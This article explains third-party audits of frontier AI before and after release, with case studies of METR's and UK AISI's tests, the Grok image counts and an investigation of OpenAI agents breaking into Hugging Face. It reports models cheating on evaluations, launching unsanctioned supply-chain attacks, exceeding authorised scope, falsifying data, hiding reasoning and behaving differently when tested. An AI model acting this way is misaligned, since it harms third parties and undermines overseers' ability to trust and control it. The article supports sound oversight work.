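# Third-party audits of frontier AI before and after deployment, and who pays the auditors

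## What a third-party audit is and when deployment begins

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an organisation outside the company that trained the system (the developer) examines it. The auditor sees things the public does not, such as internal test results, safety documents or versions of the model with the safeguards switched off. It reports whether the evidence supports the developer's safety claims, or whether the developer's systems and practices meet some standard. Accountants have long checked company accounts in a similar way, and independent laboratories have long tested consumer products. In AI the practice is recent and still mostly voluntary.

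Most of the interest is in frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Much of what a customer, an insurer or a government would want to know about these systems is confidential, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon is itself dangerous. The companies that hold this information can't publish all of it, and they also have a commercial interest in releasing their systems quickly, so outside auditors are supposed to check it on behalf of those who can't see it.

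Five assessors come up often. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It now has a team with employee-like access at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for studying how models behave. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Transluce is one of four assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models, often before the public can use them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does comparable testing for the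 American government.

### Audit, evaluation, verification and red-teaming

People in the field use these terms loosely. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025), a talk that draws on an analysis of hundreds of assessment efforts, gives the example of "red-teaming", which some people use to mean an open-ended search for unforeseen harms and others use to mean a test of one particular line of attack. A law that requires red-teaming without specifying which kind can end up producing only paperwork.

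Brundage and colleagues offer the most usable definitions. An evaluation measures or characterises some property of a model, a system or an organisation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, for instance that a training run used as much computing power as the company says. In an audit, which is broader, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance about them. Most testers would accept that red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. An audit can draw on evaluations, verification and red-teaming.

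Take Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluation of it might ask how long a software task the model can finish on its own, as METR had already asked of the earlier Claude models Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The result is a number, and it reveals nothing about how carefully Anthropic handles the model. Verification starts from something Anthropic has asserted. The company wrote a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, meaning its own argument about the danger that the model covertly undermines the work people give it, and METR published an outside review on 12 March 2026. For an earlier report of the same kind, METR had received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and had interviewed key employees. A red team, by contrast, would try to break the model or the protections around it. METR described an exercise like that two weeks after the Opus 4.6 review: one of its staff spent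 three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. (The target was the monitoring, so the exercise bears on Opus 4.6 only as far as the company relies on that monitoring to keep the model in check.)

The review is the work closest to an audit because it combines private evidence with a judgement on the developer's whole argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another Anthropic report, is similar. It assesses that report's major claims on three dimensions, including whether the evidence for them is adequate.

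Not everyone separates evaluation from audit. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists evaluations of AI systems as one of five categories of audit, alongside audits of training design, deployment, security and governance. This wider usage lets a developer say an outsider "audited" a model when the outsider only ran test questions through the public interface. By contrast, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as pilots of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", and calls for third-party evaluators with formal arrangements and commitments on access.

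### Who counts as a third party

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by who appoints them. An internal auditor works within the organisation being audited. An external auditor is independent but hired by the organisation, usually under a contract that sets the scope of the work. A third-party auditor is an outsider the organisation did not hire, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit. By this definition, an accounting firm that a company hires to audit its books is an external auditor, not a third-party one.

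Brundage and colleagues would call that same firm a third party. Their definition covers non-profit and for-profit auditors, whether or not the developer pays them, though they worry a good deal about the payment. But it excludes a company's own audit department, even when the company describes it as independent. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses the loosest definition, counting anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that would include employees on the company's other teams, which can't be what most readers of an audit report expect.

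The strict definition is cleaner, but it would leave almost no third-party audits of frontier AI, because an outsider with no agreement of any kind rarely gets to see non-public information unless it is a regulator with legal powers. It seems better to use "third party" for any organisation outside the developer and to ask separately who hired it and who pays.

Bogen treats independence as a spectrum, with a trade-off between access and freedom to publish. Assessors who have no relationship with a company can say what they like, but they often lack the technical access to check a claim, or even to tell whether the data they have is accurate. A contracted team sees more but may face limits on what it can share and when. The terms of a contract can change this trade-off. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scheme has three tiers. In the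 lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrower reviews and need the company's approval before they publish. The middle tier gets more information and needs no prior permission. METR, the only organisation in the top tier, also has employee-like access. Access and freedom to publish rise together in this scheme, though the developer still decides which tier each organisation is in.

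Developers still need internal safety teams. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, holds that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it, because internal teams know their own systems deeply. The Forum has an interest in saying so, but Apollo Research, which has the opposite interest, concedes that developers have more context on their own training runs than an outsider can feasibly build up.

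### The stages of a model's life

A model usually passes through six stages, and an outsider can in principle examine every one of them.

During **training** the developer sets the model's internal parameters, or weights, and saves intermediate versions called checkpoints. An auditor can look at the training data, the computing power and the design of the run, and can test the checkpoints. Apollo argues for letting outsiders in this early because detecting scheming takes different expertise from building models, and one evaluator can use that expertise at several developers. The evaluator can also review sensitive material and report only a conclusion.

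**Internal deployment** comes next, or overlaps with training. The company's staff use the model for real work, such as writing code. At this stage, an auditor often needs to examine the systems and practices around the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments, and how the company responds to concerning behaviour.

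During **limited access**, selected customers or testers get the model before everyone else, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public version will have. Outside assessors have traditionally started work around this point. Apollo writes that, until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

**Release** is the moment when people beyond the developer and its chosen testers can use the model. Journalists and academics can then test it without asking permission. They use a configuration, meaning a particular version of the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and settings. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users.

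**Updates** after release can matter as much as the release itself. UK AISI suggests retesting after significant changes, such as a new tool linked to the model, fine-tuning (further training) for a specialised field, or the ability to handle longer inputs. It also suggests retesting after developments outside the company, since other people's research may give users new ways to draw abilities out of an old model. At the end of 2025, practice fell well short of this. Brundage and colleagues describe assessments as one-off snapshots and say that companies frequently updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess them.

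**Withdrawal** gets the least attention. A company that stops selling a model may still hold the weights, which thieves may want, and may keep using the model internally. Some customers may also have custom copies in their own data centres. To confirm a withdrawal, an auditor would have to ask about all of these, because checking the public product wouldn't reveal them.

### Where "before" ends and "after" begins

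Audits can be divided simply by stage into those before deployment and those after it. Cen and Alur draw a related distinction between retrospective and prospective audits. A retrospective audit evaluates what a system has already done, whether in response to an event, at regular intervals or continuously. A prospective audit either takes place before deployment or tests the system on situations that have not yet arisen. Such an audit can therefore happen years after release, for example when an auditor tests a widely used model on a hypothetical emergency.

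Kim and colleagues use "audit" mainly for checks after deployment and "assurance" for constructive work throughout a system's life. Their distinction comes from accounting and explains some of the confusion when a developer and a regulator both say they favour audits. The word "deployment" causes more difficulty.

Brundage and colleagues count a system as deployed once a company makes it available for "direct, economically relevant use by internal or external parties", so deployment can begin before public release. Suppose a developer's engineers start using a new model in March to write the company's software, outside assessors test it in June, and the public gets it in July. Under this definition the model was deployed in March, though almost everyone would call the June test "pre-deployment". The difference matters because, as Apollo points out, some of the most severe risks may arise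 during internal use, when a misaligned model could start running copies of itself inside the company without permission or try to corrupt its successor. The June test is three months late for those risks, but on time for the risk that a member of the public uses the model to commit fraud. "Pre-release" is therefore the accurate name for such an audit, and "pre-deployment" is accurate only if the auditor also finished before internal use began.

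It can still be unclear when deployment begins. A checkpoint used only for testing is not deployed, but it arguably becomes deployed when a researcher uses it to fix a bug in the company's own code. Nobody may have recorded the date when that happened.

The second difficult case is harm without deployment. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems. A test is not economically relevant use, so the agents were not deployed under the definition above. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Investigators of such an event reconstruct what a system did, as they would in a post-deployment audit, but they can do so before any release.

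Apollo's older text handles both cases better than a single dividing line does. It uses the concept of a system's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities the system has for influencing the world. Releasing a model to the public widens its affordances, but so does giving it to staff or connecting it to the internet for a test. Apollo proposes that auditors assess the risk at each such change. A busy developer makes these changes all the time, so an outside organisation that visits only occasionally could not review every one. This is a large part of why Apollo wants evaluators stationed inside the developer.

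### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same model can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. A high level does not mean the findings are favorable, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The levels depend heavily on access. With black-box access an auditor sends inputs to the model and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view inside, such as the model's intermediate reasoning or the raw scores from which it picks each word. White-box access opens up everything, including weights, architecture and training data. (The scheme is a little untidy here, since it gives AAL-1 auditors some of what its own glossary calls grey-box access.)

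| Level and duration | Access | What auditors can detect | What they take on trust | Example conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited.** A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, with filters on or off; a small set of internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
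| **AAL-2, moderate.** Months at least | Grey-box access; safety documents, decision records and sample logs; interviews across departments | Negligence; practice that departs from policy; cherry-picked test results | That the areas sampled are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
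| **AAL-3, high.** Several years | White-box access to all models; records of computing use; any process or employee | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Records of computing use rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| **AAL-4, very high.** Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a wholly new evasion technique or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company keeps to limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even if it tries to cheat |

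An AAL-1 audit covers one system, so it can be right about a company's main chatbot while leaving unexamined a riskier internal model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. AAL-2 auditors look at more of the company, rely mainly on evidence they have gathered directly, and check that the model they tested is the one the company runs. Below AAL-3, auditors look for mistakes and carelessness, and a company determined to deceive them would probably succeed. The paper's AAL-4 standard is borrowed from the verification of arms control treaties and designed with possible agreements between the United States and China in mind.

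In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were uncertain about both, and costs would rise at each level. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. These recommendations call for some caution because several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organisations that would carry out such audits. AAL-1 is also a low minimum, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. They also say that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist", yet they count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage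 report among the first AAL-1 audits.

An audit can fall between levels of the scale, and METR's position at Anthropic since October 2026 looks like such a case. Its team can talk to employees much as a colleague would, which goes further than the interviews of AAL-2. But Infobae reports that customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits, and without the architecture the team lacks the white-box access that AAL-3 requires.

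## Audits before release

Few outside assessors have a position like METR's at Anthropic, and most work to tight deadlines. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report OpenAI released with its flagship model on 3 September 2026, says that the company's experience of deploying Astra internally shaped the safeguards for the public version. The outside tests of Astra took place before its public release, but may therefore have come after its internal deployment.

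### From contract to release decision

An audit before release starts with a contract or, for the government institutes, a voluntary agreement. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts as custom-made, with terms the public rarely sees, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. The agreement also defines the assessor's task. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some assessors check the developer's own evaluations, for instance by re-running them, while others use their own methods. Developers also hire outsiders when they lack staff or specialist knowledge, and the Forum acknowledges that this work is less about judging safety claims.

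The developer then gives assessors access to the model, normally through an API, which lets their software send it tasks while the weights stay on the developer's machines. For its audit of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship before Astra, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which, judging by the name, lacks the usual guardrails. It also received the model's raw chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers), a set-up guide for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra, so the public presumably received a slightly different one.

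Assessors then test the model with its safeguards on, off or both ways. These safeguards include the model's training to refuse some requests and separate programs, called classifiers, that monitor for dangerous exchanges and block them. Tests with every safeguard on show what a customer would encounter, while tests with the classifiers off show what the model could do for someone who got round them, or what it might do by itself if they failed. OpenAI says the classifiers were switched off in one of UK AISI's cyber tests to measure the model's underlying capability. A result is hard to interpret unless the assessor says which set-up they used.

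The assessor sends a draft of its findings to the developer. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff under a non-disclosure agreement. METR thinks it very reasonable for developers to check for confidential details, and says the two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check for nothing else. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

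Outside assessments are often reported twice. The developer summarises the work in its own words in its system card, and the assessor may publish a fuller account later. OpenAI published its summary of UK AISI's work on Astra on release day, and UK AISI published its own report 25 days later.

The developer alone decides whether to release a model. OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Roughly, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also decided which safeguards would make it acceptable to release such a model, and then released Astra.

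### The argument, and the case of open weights

Why go to this trouble before release, when a released model is so much easier to study? The argument has three premises:

1. Some of the harms that follow a release cannot be undone.
2. Tests before release can reveal the danger in time.
3. The developer will act differently because of what the tests reveal.

An audit before release can prevent damage that a later audit could only describe, if the harms are irreversible, the tests can detect the danger, and the developer would act on the findings. If the harms were reversible, it would probably be better to release the model gradually and learn from real use. Tests that miss the danger would give false reassurance. If the developer would release the model whatever the auditor found, the audit might still warn customers, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the release itself.

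An audit before release is the last chance to keep a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation, because the developer can't withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them. The developer also can't monitor use or block dangerous requests, because its classifiers run on its own servers and the copies don't. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, and whoever holds the weights can try to train it away. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on one such protection for open-weight protein models, filtering the data used in the first stage of training. The filtering worked and was selective, but it would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

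The premise is weaker for models like GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, because OpenAI keeps their weights and can tighten the filters, ban a user or withdraw the model. But these steps can't reverse an attack that has already happened. If an agent slips malicious code into a popular open-source program, the code can reach many computers before OpenAI responds.

Closed models also don't stay ahead for long. UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stays near that size, auditors who test a closed model in the autumn are also learning what anyone will be able to download in the spring. Once an equally capable open model is out, holding back another model seems to protect almost nobody. The case for auditing before release is therefore strongest for the first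 model to reach some dangerous level of ability.

### METR's audit of GPT-5.6 Sol

Tests may not reveal the danger in time, and METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows one way they can fail. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. A long horizon would suggest that the model could do much of the work of AI research unsupervised.

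The model cheated, and METR detected it doing so more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. It also packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what a hidden set of tests contained. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision:

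| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which made the interval very wide. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

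METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This conclusion may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside judgement on the most important question therefore depended partly on the developer's own figures.

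METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed incidents during internal use and told METR about them, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. This reasoning is sound, but it implies that this kind of audit can't settle whether a model is safe, whether or not it finds misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that checking that models aren't just getting better at evading the monitors takes deep access to internal systems, which a traditional audit before release doesn't provide.

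### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that in 10 of 122 runs of a single cyber challenge, the agents it was testing had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet. It therefore tested whether the new model, Astra, would do something similar.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model a simulated hacking exercise with a named target and a list of networks it could attack. In the scenario, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Another AI model, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, generated the replies of the computers and people Astra interacted with. Most runs opened with a compaction message, the summary that a long-running agent works from when its earlier history no longer fits in memory.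 This let the testers start Astra partway through a long and frustrating job. They generated 100 scenarios, ran each one five times with a limit of 200 turns, and kept OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

In a typical bad run, Astra noticed that some software on the target resembled a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainer, wrote and tested malicious code, created a false identity, and asked the maintainer to accept the code, sometimes after a few harmless contributions. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts something the target depends on. Astra tried to deliver the malicious code in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of scenarios, never did. Many runs ended with the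 model stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA, so Souly and colleagues treat the rates as a lower bound for this set-up.

In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, Astra reached the most severe stage in 26 of 50 runs. After the testers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Loose instructions seem to explain much of the behaviour, but 4 in 49 is still a high rate for software that people leave running unattended.

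Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

The 29% rate comes from situations the testers chose because they were likely to bring the behaviour out, so it doesn't predict how often a customer's agent will attack someone. The testers also say that OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The test does allow a comparison between models, and its result differs from OpenAI's headline finding that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Both findings can be true, since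 ordinary coding differs from a hacking exercise that has hit a dead end. But UK AISI found a kind of situation in which the ranking reversed, and finding such situations is a large part of an outside tester's job.

On release day, readers saw only an earlier UK AISI result, published in OpenAI's system card. Astra had misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 with clearer instructions. UK AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and its later report gives a rate of 29%, though this isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 12%. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI tested the model before its public release, but the system card describes follow-up experiments as still under way, so it is unclear how much of the final evidence existed when OpenAI decided to release the model.

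### Too little time, and models that notice

Astra's other assessors also had little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, agreed with OpenAI on five business days and cut down its assessment to fit, then received only four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Apollo Research had three days, two of them with fast access and a visible chain of thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that assessors accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

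Auditors can get different levels of access even from the same developer. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought in June, but Apollo could not. So when Apollo measured how often Astra noticed it was being tested, it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead of with Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor.

Test conditions also differ from real ones, so a test can overstate or understate what a model can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a test that UK AISI published on 1 December 2026, in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed. The attack was easier than it should have been because the network had no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. But UK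 AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human helper could have improved the models' results.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to pass the test. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for three months by then. OpenAI had already rated it Critical, so the result didn't overturn the rating, but it shows how far a competent tester can misjudge a model's abilities. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted 42.6 hours, so an assessor with four days could run many attempts in parallel but would hardly have time to learn from one batch, redesign the test and try again more than once.

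The most troublesome limit is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly found evidence that models misbehave less when they think they are being tested. A year later, Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. These rates count only written mentions. The true rates could be higher, because OpenAI also found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and puts less incriminating material in it.

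In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model showed a high level of awareness of being tested and Apollo had little time to test it.

In UK AISI's supply-chain test, the bias may have gone the other way, because a model that thinks the maintainer is imaginary might attack in the belief that nobody can get hurt. Astra sometimes said it was going ahead because its surroundings weren't real, and Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the rise over earlier models. They are still concerned, and rightly, because a model that can convince itself that a real target is fake is dangerous outside the laboratory. Astra attacked targets that it had earlier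 described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. For example, it dismissed one string as fake for being 63 characters long when the string had the correct 64.

### Whether an outside audit has stopped a release

There seems to be no public case of an outside audit demonstrably stopping or delaying the release of a frontier model. OpenAI had UK AISI's early findings on Astra by release day and published them alongside the model. METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI no reason to delay its release.

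Outside testing has changed products in smaller ways. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says its work with the two institutes led to real improvements in security. This was only partly a pre-release audit, because CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version later.

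On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and inclined to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. It also reports that the agent that got round its internet restrictions during training on 20 September ran on a different model.

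So test results can change a release decision, at least when the developer produces them itself. This supports the third premise, but it doesn't show that an outsider's results would have the same effect. Internal testers have the model for longer, know how the developer trained it and work close to the people who decide. UK AISI's work on the earlier Astra, which concerned the same tendency to exceed scope, may have made OpenAI examine GPT-6.1 more closely, though nobody at OpenAI has said so in the published accounts.

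Outsiders can't check much about OpenAI's reported decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not identify. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell below OpenAI's standard, or whether OpenAI would have held a more profitable model to the same standard. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to find the root cause of the behavior and build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

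The lack of a known case in which an outside audit delayed a release is weak evidence that such audits never matter. A developer that postponed a launch by two weeks because of an auditor's draft report would have little reason to announce it, and the auditor might not be allowed to. A developer could make it much easier to tell whether an audit affected a release by publishing, before the audit begins, which findings would cause a delay.

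## Checks after release and after incidents

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test the public product without an invitation from the developer. Auditors can also ask for the developer's records of how people use the system and what has gone wrong with it, investigators can reconstruct a particular incident, and a regulator can inspect the company. These checks need very different data, and different people can refuse to supply it.

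### Testing the public product

To test a public product, an outsider needs either an account or a collection of the product's past outputs. Outputs from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were unusually easy to collect because Grok answers requests publicly from an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress photographs of real women and children, and the requests rose sharply after Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

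The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised and identified 101 sexualised images of children. CCDH put the total number of Grok images at 4.6 million, and so estimated that about three million were sexualised, including more than 23,000 of children.

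With a random sample of this size, chance would shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images, and sampling error puts it between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The definition probably matters more than sampling error. CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, so an ordinary beach picture could qualify.

Two other counts used different definitions. Conger and her colleagues at the *New York Times* ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately conservative estimate was that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud found people in minimal attire in 53% of 20,000 images from a slightly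 earlier period. The percentages shouldn't be expected to match, but even the lowest implies a very large number of images.

CCDH had no inside information, so its count is an evaluation rather than an audit, and it could not cover what Grok made in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people in images. CCDH published its count on 22 January, so it measured the damage but can't have prompted that restriction.

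Most chatbot conversations are private, so outside testers have to write their own prompts. They learn what the product can be made to do, but not how often customers make it do so. A developer can't easily keep testers away from a product it sells to everyone, but it can close their accounts, block automated data collection or threaten to sue. X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexual images made without consent, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*.

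### Reading usage and incident records

An auditor needs the developer's records to find out how often a product misbehaves in private. These records include samples of conversations, monitoring alerts, complaints, account bans, and notes on each incident and how staff responded. The developer holds nearly all of them and can refuse to share them unless a law or contract requires it. Business customers may also object, since their conversations can contain trade secrets. Even METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data.

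To get around this, the auditor can write a search and have the developer run it over the logs and report only the totals. The auditor then has to check that the developer searched all the logs, which is difficult.

Incident records also contain only what a person or a monitoring program noticed, so a developer with poor monitoring could record very few incidents. An auditor should therefore plant some known misbehaviour to see whether the monitoring catches it, or at least search raw logs for incidents that the company's list omits.

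### The Hugging Face investigation

After an incident, investigators need access to nearly everything about that one event, including the logs, the model involved and the staff who dealt with it. The developer can refuse all of this. The victim also has evidence, which it can share or withhold.

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account.

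METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. The third investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that does AI safety research, and did this job under contract to METR (Redwood Research's edition of the report, 2026; METR's edition). METR and Redwood also ran a separate pilot in July and August. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

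OpenAI originally planned for the team to spend two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It invited the team back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. The extra visits changed the investigation a great deal. In the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

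To test whether this selection was complete, the investigators took random messages the agents had sent one another and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the name of the agents' message board. This time the investigators took 100 random messages, found the exact action behind 93 and identified a likely author for six more.

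If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, it would have relied on a minority of the evidence, chosen by the company under investigation. METR acknowledged in its first draft that it couldn't draw confident conclusions. But few auditors are invited back twice, and any auditor who receives a selection of records should run a test like this one.

The team had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Many of the transcripts were millions of words long or close to it. The team also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. It could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, and had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it directly.

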